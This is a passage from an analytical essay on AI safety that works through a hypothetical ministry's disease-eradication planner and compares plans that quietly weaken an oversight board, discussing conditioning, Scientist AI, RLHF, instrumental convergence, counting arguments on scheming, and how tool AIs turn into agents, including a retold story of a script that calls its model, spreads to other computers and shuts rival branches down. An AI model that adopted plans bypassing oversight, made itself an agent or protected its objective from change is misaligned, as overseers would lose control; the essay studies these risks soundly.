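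The remedy makes conditioning more effective, but it can also remove the protection that conditioning provides. If the ministry asked for a plan with an expected success of 0.72, the model would return Plan A, but at 0.78 Plan A would no longer qualify and the model would return Plan B. Hubinger and colleagues like this control over the level of reward, which they compare to a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the better options rather than always choosing the best. They also warn that careless users could ask for rewards much higher than any in the training data. To set the level safely, the ministry would need to know roughly the level at which plans begin to rely on getting round the board.

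### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues, proposes building a predictor called a Scientist AI that never learns to pursue goals. It has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It keeps no memory between questions, and it treats "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements. If this worked, the ministry could condition on the disease being gone instead of on a report that says so.

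The paper acknowledges that asking such a system for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without any reward. Sampling highly probable plans might work much like maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the plans might exploit loopholes in those rules. A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out each answer and reporting the result.

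The proposal includes several defences. Users can ask the predictor about an imagined world in which its output has no effect. The predictor can also serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that a plan breaks any plausible reading of the safety rules and rejecting the plan if that chance is too high. The guardrail can block questions with extremely improbable premises, because the predictor's answers to them are less reliable and easier to exploit.

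Suppose the guardrail rejects 95% of unsafe plans and 5% of safe ones. In the two cases worked out earlier, it would reduce the unsafe share from 2.2% to about 0.1% when safe plans usually succeed, but only from 91% to about 35% when they hardly ever do. Refusing improbable premises would help more with the hard goal. Its overall chance of success is only 1.1%, against 72% for the easier one, so a rule against premises with a probability below 5% would block the request. It would also block ambitious requests for which nearly every successful plan was safe.

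*AI Safety* (2026) describes how the predictor could supervise other software. A separate agent proposes an action, such as deploying a software patch, and the predictor forecasts its likely consequences. The ministry could check its planner's programmes this way but, as with the expert forecasters, it would have to ask about more than the chance of eradicating the disease.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue formally that their training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. Under the paper's assumptions,

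P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They expect *R* to be tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors, each making a dangerous answer look safe. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for what its answers cause.

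This argument is about hidden goals in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents that other people build around the predictor. The bound therefore covers little of the danger in a plan itself, which the guardrail and whoever writes its questions have to address.

They have a better answer to the donor problem, in which the predictor would estimate what follows from publishing each forecast and separate software would choose between 0.1 and 0.8 by explicit, auditable criteria. The choice would still influence the programme, but people could see what had made it and why.

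### What reinforcement learning changes

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that the resulting model is still a predictor, which answers as if every request included a condition such as "this text is helpful". They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. The alternative is that training produces an agent that gives whatever answers earn a high reward. A model that can predict people must already be able to represent how they pursue goals, and reinforcement learning might lead it to use that ability to choose its own answers.

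A result by Korbak and colleagues gives the hypothesis some support. Many developers penalise a model for moving too far from its original predictions. If training with such a penalty fully converges, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its prior probability times exp(reward ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of a plan's chance of success, this becomes

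new probability of *p* ∝ P(*p*) × P(success, if the executor carries out *p*)^(1/β)

With β equal to 1, this is exactly the conditioning formula. As β approaches zero, it becomes the rule of always picking the best plan. With 2% of plans unsafe to begin with, and success rates of 78% and 72%, the results are:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Unsafe share after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% |
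| 0.02 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 98% |

So even if RLHF produces a conditioned predictor, a weak penalty can make an unsafe plan nearly certain when unsafe plans have only a small advantage. In practice, developers also often stop training early instead of relying on the explicit penalty that the theory assumes, and the resulting models tend to repeat one successful kind of answer where the theory predicts more variety.

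Bengio's group is more pessimistic about reinforcement learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that a model trained only on human text is not goal-directed, but that instruction tuning and RLHF typically make it so. The group's long-term plan is therefore to train the Scientist AI from scratch. They argue that RLHF rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them, which favours steering those people over answering honestly. Their design bars any reward based on what the predictor's answers cause after release. It also bars developers from choosing among saved versions of the predictor by their results in use, since that would select for consequences in the same way. Developers could still record those results as ordinary data for a later training run.

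They argue from incentives, not from an experiment. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the slanted summaries in Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, which is some evidence of the effect. But this does not refute the conditioning hypothesis, because a pure predictor might write the same slanted summaries if asked for summaries that had led to correct decisions.

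## Whether most successful plans are dangerous

A ministry will usually get something like Plan A if it conditions a predictor on success, and Plan B if it asks for the highest score, even though both systems draw on the same possible programmes. This difference bears on a disagreement about whether the danger is in the plans themselves. Bensinger thinks it is, because he expects nearly any plan that achieves a superhumanly ambitious goal to be deadly. Zack Davis, another writer on AI safety, similarly called instrumental convergence a fact about the space of possible plans, "not AI psychology", in a group discussion. Turner replies to both in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, arguing that nobody can predict harmful plans without assuming something about how an AI selects them.

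Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. A reader objected that "psychology" suggests a humanlike mind. Turner agreed at first, but then decided to keep the word despite its flaws. The planning service has a rule for choosing among plans, so it has a psychology in this sense even though it wants nothing.

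### Counting goals and counting plans

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. The reference entry *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could recognise it as the work of technologically advanced aliens without knowing its purpose, because many different purposes would lead to a machine like that. Turner coined "success-conditioned convergence" for a different claim, that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour.

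Someone could test the claim about goals by giving the planning service 100 different requests and counting how many of the 100 plans it returned weakened the overseers. They could test the claim about plans by taking a single request, collecting every plan that would work, and counting the harmful ones. The two tests could give opposite results. If each request had 1,000 workable plans and only the highest-scoring one weakened an overseer, the service would return a harmful plan all 100 times, although 99.9% of the workable plans were harmless.

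Turner argues that both claims depend on psychology. The first depends on how a system turns a goal into a plan. The second depends on psychology because of the word "most". There are endlessly many possible plans, so "most" has no meaning until someone chooses how to weight them. Bensinger weights them by length. Turner describes this as drawing plans at random with those weights and discarding the ones that fail, which is a guess about how AIs come up with plans.

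The choice of weights can make a large difference. Plan B is Plan A with a separate fund added. In a common form of length-weighting, each extra bit halves a plan's weight, so if a compact code could describe the fund in 20 bits, Plan A would get about a million times the weight of Plan B. If the weights instead reflected what officials write, and 2% of their programmes weaken oversight, as assumed earlier, safe programmes would outnumber unsafe ones by about 45 to 1 among the successes. Choosing the highest-scoring plan gives all the weight to Plan B.

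Length-weighting favours the safe plan here because the board already exists, and leaving it alone adds no words to the plan. This doesn't refute Bensinger, who was considering goals so hard that ordinary plans of this kind would fail. But it does mean that length-weighting does not generally favour harmful plans, so his conclusion must depend on his reasons for thinking that safe plans would fail.

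### The alignment tax

Turner accepts that the world limits what a planner can do. He imagines a long hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. Nobody in the hallway can eat both fruits within the next minute, whatever their character, but the doors don't determine which fruit a person will choose.

He then compares two rules for choosing plans, which *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* sets out formally. Write *S*(*p*) for the chance that plan *p* succeeds:

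pure-success rule: choose the plan with the highest *S*(*p*)

safe-success rule: choose the safe plan with the highest *S*(*p*)

alignment tax = highest *S*(*p*) among all plans − highest *S*(*p*) among safe plans

With only Plans A and B available, the ministry's tax is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06. In Turner's view, the size of the tax is a fact about the world, but whether a planner accepts it depends on the planner.

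At one extreme, no safe plan can succeed, so the tax equals the entire chance of success and the danger lies in the task. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever, and he notes that neither Bensinger nor Davis thinks their cases are like this. At the other extreme, safe plans are easy to find and the tax is zero, so any danger comes from how the planner chooses. A planner that considers only the chance of success could still choose a dangerous plan. For example, if setting up the fund lowered the chance of success by 0.08 instead of 0.02, both programmes would score 0.72 and the pure-success rule could pick either.

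Between these extremes, different planners will choose differently from the same options. Turner contrasts Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, with "MechaHitler", a name that xAI's Grok chatbot used for itself in 2025. He suggests that an honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan likely to succeed and keep looking until it found a safe one that worked. He thinks MechaHitler would be less likely to do this.

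Looking for longer is good advice, but finding a better safe plan lowers the tax only if the harmful step doesn't improve that plan too. Suppose the ministry's planner finds Plan C, the harmless strain of the microbe, which has a 0.77 chance of success and leaves the board alone. The tax would fall to 0.01 if adding the fund didn't also improve Plan C. But if the board would halt Plan C one time in ten, as it would Plan A, then Plan C would succeed about 86% of the time without interruption. Adding the fund would then give Plan C a score of about 0.84 and a tax of about 0.07, slightly more than before.

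Turner leaves open the weaker conjecture that optimising hard for success will, by default, produce planners that select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. He does not argue that building very powerful AI is safe, or that such systems won't tend to select dangerous plans.

This conjecture supplies most of the case for worrying about the ministry's planner. The planner's developers wrote the pure-success rule themselves, so nobody has to guess at the planner's psychology. Developers also have a commercial reason to use that rule if clients compare planners by their success rates. Turner notes that this is an argument about economic competition, and that it still requires reasoning about how AIs trade safety for success.

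The share of plans that are unsafe matters most for a planner that accepts the first programme scoring above 0.7. If one in 1,000 acceptable programmes is unsafe, that planner will return an unsafe programme for about one request in 1,000. The share matters less for the ministry's planner, which returns only the highest-scoring programme.

### Gas in two containers

In the discussion under *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, a reader accepted that an AI's design matters in principle but doubted that this answers Bensinger. The reader imagined someone closing a sliding door between two equal containers of gas, hoping to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. The person will fail, and the obvious explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. A device could in principle track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them through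 in only one direction, but that hardly weakens the explanation of why an ordinary person with an ordinary door fails.

The reader thought that most programs that lead to uploaded minds might also kill humanity, and that this might be roughly the right explanation for why a real attempt would go badly. Turner replied that it would still be wrong to blame the space of programs instead of the way people generate them. The reader answered that the discussion had not established whether AI resembles the gas, and did not claim to know.

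This is a good objection to anyone who treats Turner's logical point as reassurance. But the gas example works so well because the particles are numerous and move almost independently. With 100 particles, the chance of finding more than 55 on a given side is about 14%. With 10,000, the chance of finding more than 5,500 is less than one in 10²². Nearly any ordinary way of closing the door gives the same result. Plans don't have this property, as the huge differences between the weightings of Plans A and B show. A planner that learned from human documents is also somewhat like the tracking device, because what it learned systematically favours some plans.

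### How good the aim has to be

Shah's view that consequentialist reasoning is frightening only to the extent that it is "aimed" at a bad goal is also a claim about psychology in Turner's sense. In his draft summary in Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah wrote that developers select systems for impressive results, which does not constrain the goals the systems' plans serve. He concluded that we should expect catastrophe unless someone found a way to constrain those goals. Yudkowsky asked him to drop that condition and write only that catastrophe was the default, because Yudkowsky didn't think in those terms and didn't want to rule out large parts of the space of possible solutions.

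Turner's tax helps show how accurate the aim has to be. Suppose the ministry subtracts a penalty *k* from the score of any plan that weakens the board. The planner will choose Plan A whenever *k* is above 0.06, so penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 all work. Giving credit for each halt left much less room for error, because the credit had to fall between 0.6 and 0.8. But in the earlier example of a very hard goal, where the best safe plans succeed 0.1% of the time and unsafe ones 50%, the tax is 0.499, so penalties of 0.1 and 0.3 would both fail. Shah's optimism is therefore most plausible for tasks with a small tax, where a rough estimate of what people care about is enough. Like Drexler's checks, the penalty works only if something recognises the fund as a way round the board.

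Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives another reason to think that aim matters. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that predicting a catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

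This works well for agents with many values, but the planning service optimizes for only one. Its score has no term for fairness or the rule of law, so the planner is like a version of Thorstad who cares only about money. The penalty *k* would work somewhat like a moral scruple.

Thorstad thinks language models may already have enough moral understanding to handle badly stated goals. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about plans, because he named the atrocity in his question. A model that would never suggest infecting everyone might still write a plan that includes a separate fund for paying contractors.

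### The dispute over counting arguments

Turner's objection to "most plans" is part of a wider dispute about whether counting the ways an AI could turn out can help predict what it will do. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. That argument relies on the claim that many more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well.

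Belrose and Pope constructed a parallel argument with a false conclusion. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Such networks learn to generalise to new sums, but counting functions predicts that they will fail, because almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data and failed on everything else, often with settings close to those of networks that generalise. Ordinary training avoids these bad networks. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

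Critics replied that this defeats only a count that gives every function equal weight. Many more settings of a network produce a simple function than a complicated one, so a count of the settings predicts that networks will generalise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. He still thought such a count would favour unwanted goals, because a capable schemer with almost any goal would give the right answers in training. But he conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, which is some evidence against that conclusion.

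These replies rescue the argument by adding a claim about which functions training favours, which is the kind of assumption Turner wants people to state. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain why they have to state it. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. It has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line. The chance is 1/3 if you join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

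A commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and pointed out that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, but evolution produced legs without much difficulty. The author allows that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train AI. That seems right for plans too. If we knew that most conceivable plans were harmful, we would have a reason to check where a planner's candidate plans come from, but we couldn't predict from that alone which plan it will return.

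### Planners trained on human writing

Before any further training, a language model gives a plan roughly the probability that people would have written it in response to the same request, rather than a probability based on its length. A 300-page programme with budgets, procurement rules and a chapter on inspections may therefore get far more weight than a four-line plan that nobody would write. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Evolution modified proteins that already worked instead of drawing them at random. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from existing systems and from data produced mostly by people.

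Belrose and Pope imagine a planner of this kind in a hospital. A language model proposes plans for an operation, a second model estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that even with a huge number of candidates, the system would find plans that exploit errors in the second model rather than plans to blackmail the hospital's administrator. For example, it might have staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

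This is plausible for a second model that has only learned which features of past plans were correlated with lawsuits. It would be less plausible for a model that could accurately predict what happens when people carry out a new plan, and developers of long-range planners want that kind of accuracy. The ministry's planner finds Plan B because it correctly predicts what the board will do.

If a planner conditions on success instead of picking the highest score, the protection it gets from human habits has a calculable minimum. Because no plan can succeed more than 100% of the time, conditioning can multiply the odds of getting an unsafe plan by at most

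1 ÷ (success rate of safe plans)

If 2% of candidate plans are unsafe and safe plans succeed 72% of the time, at most about 2.8% of successful plans are unsafe, even if every unsafe plan succeeds. If safe plans succeed only one time in 1,000, the unsafe share could be as high as 95%.

For goals beyond human precedent, the success rate of safe plans is unknown and could be very low. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so no archive contains plans that achieved it, and most of the proposals people have written would presumably fail. A model could still write such plans in a responsible style, with review boards and safety chapters, but any filter strong enough to find one that worked might discard nearly all of them. Gyges concedes that some training targets, such as pure mathematics and perhaps some kinds of adversarial training, contain little or nothing of human values, and that systems trained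 only on those would learn few humanlike values and be hard to guide. Bensinger's length-weighting therefore describes current planners poorly, but replacing it with a weighting based on human writing is much less reassuring about his example than about the ministry's.

### Measuring the tax

Turner's essay doesn't estimate the tax for any real task. A researcher could do so by having a planner produce 1,000 candidate plans for one task and asking reviewers, who don't see the scores, to mark the plans that weaken oversight. The estimated tax is the best score among all the plans minus the best score among the unmarked ones. Repeating this with 10, 100 and 10,000 candidates would show whether the tax grows as the planner considers more plans.

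Random errors would bias this estimate, because the top-rated plan in a larger group tends to be more overrated. Suppose 980 candidates are safe, 20 are unsafe, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If all the candidates were equally good, the top-rated safe plan would be overrated by about 0.16 on average and the top-rated unsafe plan by about 0.09. That difference of about 0.07 would be enough to hide a tax of 0.06. The researcher would need to score both plans again with fresh forecasts, or test them.

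Testing is practical for tasks that a simulator can run quickly, such as managing a computer network or a simulated supply chain. To distinguish a success rate of 0.72 from one of 0.78 with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need more than 400 runs of each plan. Nobody can do this with ten-year programmes, but historical records could supply some of the numbers. If *h* is the chance that the board halts a programme, *r* is the chance that a halted programme would have succeeded if it had continued, and *c* is what it costs to get round the board, then

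tax = *h* × *r* − *c*

The earlier calculation assumed that halted programmes were as promising as the rest, with *r* at 0.8, which gives a tax of 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. But a competent board would mostly halt programmes that were failing. If those had only a 0.2 chance of recovering, the tax would be 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, and the planner would gain nothing by avoiding the board. Researchers could estimate *r* by comparing halted programmes with similar ones that a board nearly halted but allowed to continue. Ministries could then lower the tax by improving their boards' judgement, without changing the planner.

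A separate experiment would measure how much chance of success a particular planner gives up to avoid an unsafe plan. Researchers could give it a series of tasks that differ only in the advantage of weakening oversight, which would rise from one percentage point to fifty, and record where it switches to the unsafe plan. A planner following the pure-success rule would switch at one percentage point. A planner trained on human writing might switch much later, and its switching point might also move if the researchers described the harmful step in less obvious words.

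## Plans that build agents or call the planner again

The ministry's planner cannot provide for everything that might happen in ten years, however long it makes the plan. A new strain of the disease may appear, or a contractor may go bankrupt. The planner can write branches for such events, but the branches multiply. If 20 yes-or-no events could each change what the ministry should do next, a complete plan would need about a million branches. A ministry that asked the planner again every month would need only 120 short plans, each based on the latest news.

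A planner that scores outcomes will therefore tend to favour plans with a re-invocation, a step that calls the planner again, usually with new information. A plan that appoints an AI agent to run the programme continuously may score even higher. An outbreak that doubles every week grows sixteenfold in the four weeks between monthly plans, but only by about 10% if an agent responds within a day.

Even when the board doesn't interfere, Plan A fails 20% of the time. Suppose half of those failures come from events no document could have covered. Suppose also that monthly calls would prevent half of the failures from such events, and an agent would prevent four-fifths of them.

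| Programme | Chance of success if the board never halts it | Chance of success if the board halts one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed document (Plan A) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Monthly calls to the planner | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| Standing agent | 0.88 | 0.792 |

The agent programme scores higher than Plan B's 0.78 without changing the board's powers. But the agent would be pursuing eradication for ten years, and in year two it might think of the separate fund. If the planner predicted this, it would score the programme at 0.88 − 0.02 = 0.86, the same score it would give a document that set up both the agent and the fund. A penalty on documents that include a way to bypass the board would then favour the document that only appoints the agent. Officials could read that whole document without finding a harmful step, because nobody would have written the step yet.

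*Tools want to become agents* argues more broadly that, for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI writing the plan into an agent with the same goal. The best plan uses the client's resources as effectively as possible, and that AI is one of them. The plan might not say this openly. It could make the AI an agent indirectly, by arranging for people to consult it often and always follow its advice.

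The essay concludes that the tool is "motivated" to bring this about. That is too strong a claim for the ministry's planner, which gains nothing from becoming an agent and would recommend a rival company's system if it predicted better results. A reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create agents, because the agents would keep running. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop ends only the planner's own work, so the plan can still recommend something that never stops.

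### The paperclip script

A system needs very little to produce such a plan, as Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer, illustrated in the 2022 story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. The user in the story has built a text predictor with excellent intuition but no goals and no memory between answers. Each step of its output involves the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. The user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it answers with a short shell script, a list of commands for a computer to run:

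1. Ask the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, ask the model for code that would carry it out.
3. Run that code.

Each query opens with the same text, which states the goal of getting the most paperclips by tomorrow and explains how to call the model again. The user works out what the script does, decides not to run it, and returns to the original advice.

Veedrac then imagines other outcomes. The script might have crashed, or placed a pile of unwanted orders. Or the model, on some calls, might have detected that the effort was badly coordinated and rewritten the program that was calling it. In this last scenario, the programs spread to other computers that the user's command history shows how to reach. One branch starts keeping its results in a database, becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down.

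The first half of the story makes a convincing case that an answer can itself be an agent. The model only had to know that language models can write simple programs and judge that this would help. It didn't need to know about itself. A reader of *Tools want to become agents* had suggested that a tool would start to become an agent once it could model its own internal workings, but Veedrac's model knows it is a language model only because the prompt says so, and it has to guess the command for calling itself.

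In the second half, the script works and grows, which is much harder to believe. The command is a guess, so the script would fail until somebody corrected it. The printed script also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so every request for code would reach the model without the idea. A user could fix both faults in a minute, but the later growth needs a great many generated programs to work together without anyone repairing them. Veedrac argues that any sufficiently smart model would foresee program failures and handle them, which may be true of some future model, but the story is not evidence for it.

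The title of Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* means that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, and that agents are how this ability does harm. In the comments, Veedrac calls agenthood "primarily a way to actualize power, rather than a source of it". A dog is an agent, but that doesn't make it dangerous. One reader pointed out that many highly optimised outputs, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, are harmless. Veedrac replied that such a number is safe because it comes from a very narrow domain. A plan for getting that measurement could involve almost anything.

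One critic complained that the post built elaborate explanations around a high-level intuition and read "more like a story than an argument". The critic also objected to separating planning from agency, because people have to think while carrying out a plan as well as while writing it. On this view, Yudkowsky's claim that one line of code separates an oracle from an agent is true only in an extreme case and misleads people about realistic ones.

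Veedrac answered that working out good steps is a different skill from carrying them out or wanting them carried out, and that the model in the story produces its steps on demand instead of planning everything in advance. The critic then admitted they hadn't read the post carefully, but thought the concerns still applied to Veedrac's reply.

The critic is right that carrying out a long plan takes thought, and the ministry's numbers depend on it. The same planner scores 0.72 without the loop of observing, planning and acting and 0.765 with it, so the loop matters more than Veedrac's remark about power suggests. But because carrying out a long plan takes thought, a good planner would recommend such a loop, so the objection strengthens the case that plans will include one.

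### Ten years, one month at a time

Suppose now that the planner only ever looks one month ahead. On the first of each month, a scheduling program sends it a written objective, "no infected districts at the end of year ten", and a log of progress so far. The planner returns the month's work that should leave the fewest infected districts by the end of that month. If the country starts with 1,200 infected districts and each plan clears ten more than the disease reclaims, the last plan clears the last ten:

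effective horizon = number of calls × period covered by each call = 120 × 1 month = 10 years

The planner keeps no memory between calls, and nobody trains it on the results. The scheduling program keeps the effort going by sending the objective in each request, and the planner supplies the skill. If the ministry switched to another company's planner in year five, the new one would continue from the same objective and log. If an official changed the objective to a different disease, the next plan would target that disease. In the paperclip script, the text at the start of each query serves the same purpose as the ministry's written objective.

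A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* pointed out that a language model can pass information to itself for later by writing it into its prompt. Veedrac doubted that a model would start doing this on its own, because training to predict ordinary text would penalise it. In the ministry's case, the scheduling program passes the log along, so the model doesn't need to start doing it.

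Whether this arrangement would lead to the separate fund depends on how the planner scores each month. If it counts infected districts at the end of the month, including the fund would not raise the score, just as it did not when the service scored only the first year. But the ministry might find that this scoring makes the planner neglect slow work such as breeding resistant seed, and have it maximise the estimated chance of eradication by year ten instead. Setting up the fund would then raise the score by 0.06 in the first month.

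This second score brings back the whole ten-year horizon. In dynamic programming, a standard method for decisions made in stages,

best chance of success now = the highest value, over this month's possible actions, of E[ best chance of success next month ]

If the planner's estimates of next month's chances are accurate, choosing one month at a time gives the same actions as planning the whole decade at once.

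The same difference affects whether plans protect the objective. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some minister will change the objective during the ten years, and that an uninterrupted programme succeeds 80% of the time. A plan that prevented any change could then raise the chance of eradication by up to four percentage points. The chance of a change in any single month is only about one in 2,300, so a planner that counted only that month's results would gain almost nothing by locking the file.

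Small risks also accumulate over repeated calls. If a predictor conditioned on success wrote each monthly plan independently, with the earlier one-in-46 chance of the plan being unsafe, the ministry would have a 93% chance of carrying out at least one unsafe plan over the ten years.

### The economic pressure on tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that competition will turn tools into agents even if no plan recommends it. Customers want results, so they prefer arriving at their destination without driving to receiving good advice about the route. People also slow the process down. By Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process can gain from speeding up one part,

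greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the time taken by the part that stays the same)

If human oversight takes half the time in a high-frequency trading decision, a faster algorithm can at most double the overall speed, but a firm that removed the human oversight could go much faster.

People can also become the source of errors. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Human players now mostly prepare openings for the programs.

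Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose what to study and how long to spend on each problem. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. In principle an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only give advice.

The first argument is stronger for some kinds of work than others. If the ministry takes 40 days to deal with an outbreak, and officials spend four of them approving the response, removing the officials would make it at most 11% faster. This fits Drexler's point that strategy leaves people time to deliberate. The argument about learning covers many choices that have little to do with acting in the world. For example, a program that picks its own training images takes actions in Gwern's sense but has no influence over an oversight board. Gwern also acknowledges that regulation and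 fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

Gwern has a good reply to Karnofsky's example of Google Maps as a tool. Google wants user traffic and advertising revenue, and Gwern expects that it constantly tests variations on users and learns how they respond. The program also receives traffic data from those users. Gwern suggests that, from the outside, the whole business behaves like an agent with a hidden goal, even though its designers meant to build a tool. As in the ministry's monthly arrangement, the objective lies outside the part that does the planning.

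Developers have largely done what Gwern expected, and now sell language-model agents that launch sub-agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI companies are deliberately making their systems agentic because users want it and "it makes business sense".

Someone who accepts Drexler's picture of services can reply that a plan to build an agent is a visible proposal, and people can refuse it. This is a good reply to the most obvious cases. An agent that runs an eradication programme needs a budget, passwords and authority over contractors, all of which officials have to grant. A request for all that is much easier to notice than a payment arrangement on page 140. Veedrac's user refused the script without difficulty, and Veedrac grants that refusing would have been harder if the model had been an agent trying to get the user to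 run it.

But choosing monthly calls over the agent would lower the ministry's chance of success from 0.792 to 0.765, and competing ministries or companies might accept the agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* observes that anyone who had safe AI could probably build dangerous agents by the same methods, whether or not the safe AI was made of tools. The essay therefore treats this as a danger for every approach to AI safety, not as a particular objection to tools.

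### Writing a rule against agents

The ministry might prefer to exclude such steps in advance. Veedrac tries the simplest rule, in which the user tells the model that it may not call itself. The model replies that the user should get another model and give it much the same request. The ministry could extend the ban to all AI models, but then it couldn't use one to translate leaflets for farmers.

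A rule against "agents" needs a definition of the word, and the readers who discussed *Tools want to become agents* couldn't settle on one. They counted a driverless car as an agent but not a Roomba or a thermostat. One reader imagined a medical robot that wrote its own treatment programs and revised them as patients responded. The robot didn't seem like an agent to that reader while it kept to medicine, but it would begin to seem like one if it started nutrition and clean-water programmes.

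The ministry can instead ask what each system does:

| System | Uses an AI model | Reacts to results | Acts on new instructions that nobody has read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat in the seed store | No | Yes | No |
| Leaflet translation that officials check | Yes | No | No |
| Monthly plans that officials read | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spraying drone that uses AI to choose its route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
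| Veedrac's script | Yes | No | Yes |
| Standing agent with a budget | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ban on systems that react to results would rule out the thermostat but allow the script, which, as written, tries each idea once and never checks the result. The last column picks out the script and the standing agent, but also the drone. The drone is acceptable because it can only fly and spray, while the script runs any code it receives and the agent can spend money on anything.

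A usable rule would therefore be that no system may act on instructions nobody has read, unless people have approved a list of everything it can do. This allows the first four systems in the table and excludes the last two. It also applies to whatever the executor switches on, even if the planner doesn't describe it as an agent.

The list would need careful wording, since "pay contractors" could cover payments through the separate fund. The rule also depends on officials reading what they approve. If they sign each monthly plan without reading it, the ministry and the planner together do much the same as the standing agent, without any extra software that could be banned.

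## Bounded tasks, budgets and deadlines

The ministry could also limit the task by fixing how much the programme may spend, when it must finish and how much success is enough. Drexler describes planning as using finite materials, time and money to reach ends that are bounded in space, time and value, and he thinks essentially all practical tasks are, or could be, limited in this way.

To illustrate the lack of limits, Drexler cites Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who remarked around 1990 that a machine aiming only to play the best possible game of chess could turn everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence applies to a wide range of goals, but only those of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and making it more intelligent would not change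 that. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown would only waste effort.

Drexler also argues that stronger optimization can make a system safer. A racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers left out everything that didn't add speed. Similarly, optimizing an AI system for a bounded task removes abilities the task doesn't need. He says this reduces risk only if the system's score is also lowered for the resources it uses and for its effects outside the task.

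The ministry's request is limited to one country and ten years, but it includes no penalty for side effects. The planner therefore has the same reason to drop reports to auditors as a car designer has to leave out the back seats.

### Budgets

A budget rules out expensive ways of weakening oversight. If the programme has $100 million, it can't spend $40 million on a campaign to abolish the board and still replace the country's seed stocks. But the separate fund in Plan B might cost only $300,000, or 0.3% of the total. If the budget were tighter, the planner would first cut whatever contributed least. The fund would probably survive, because it adds six percentage points to the chance of success.

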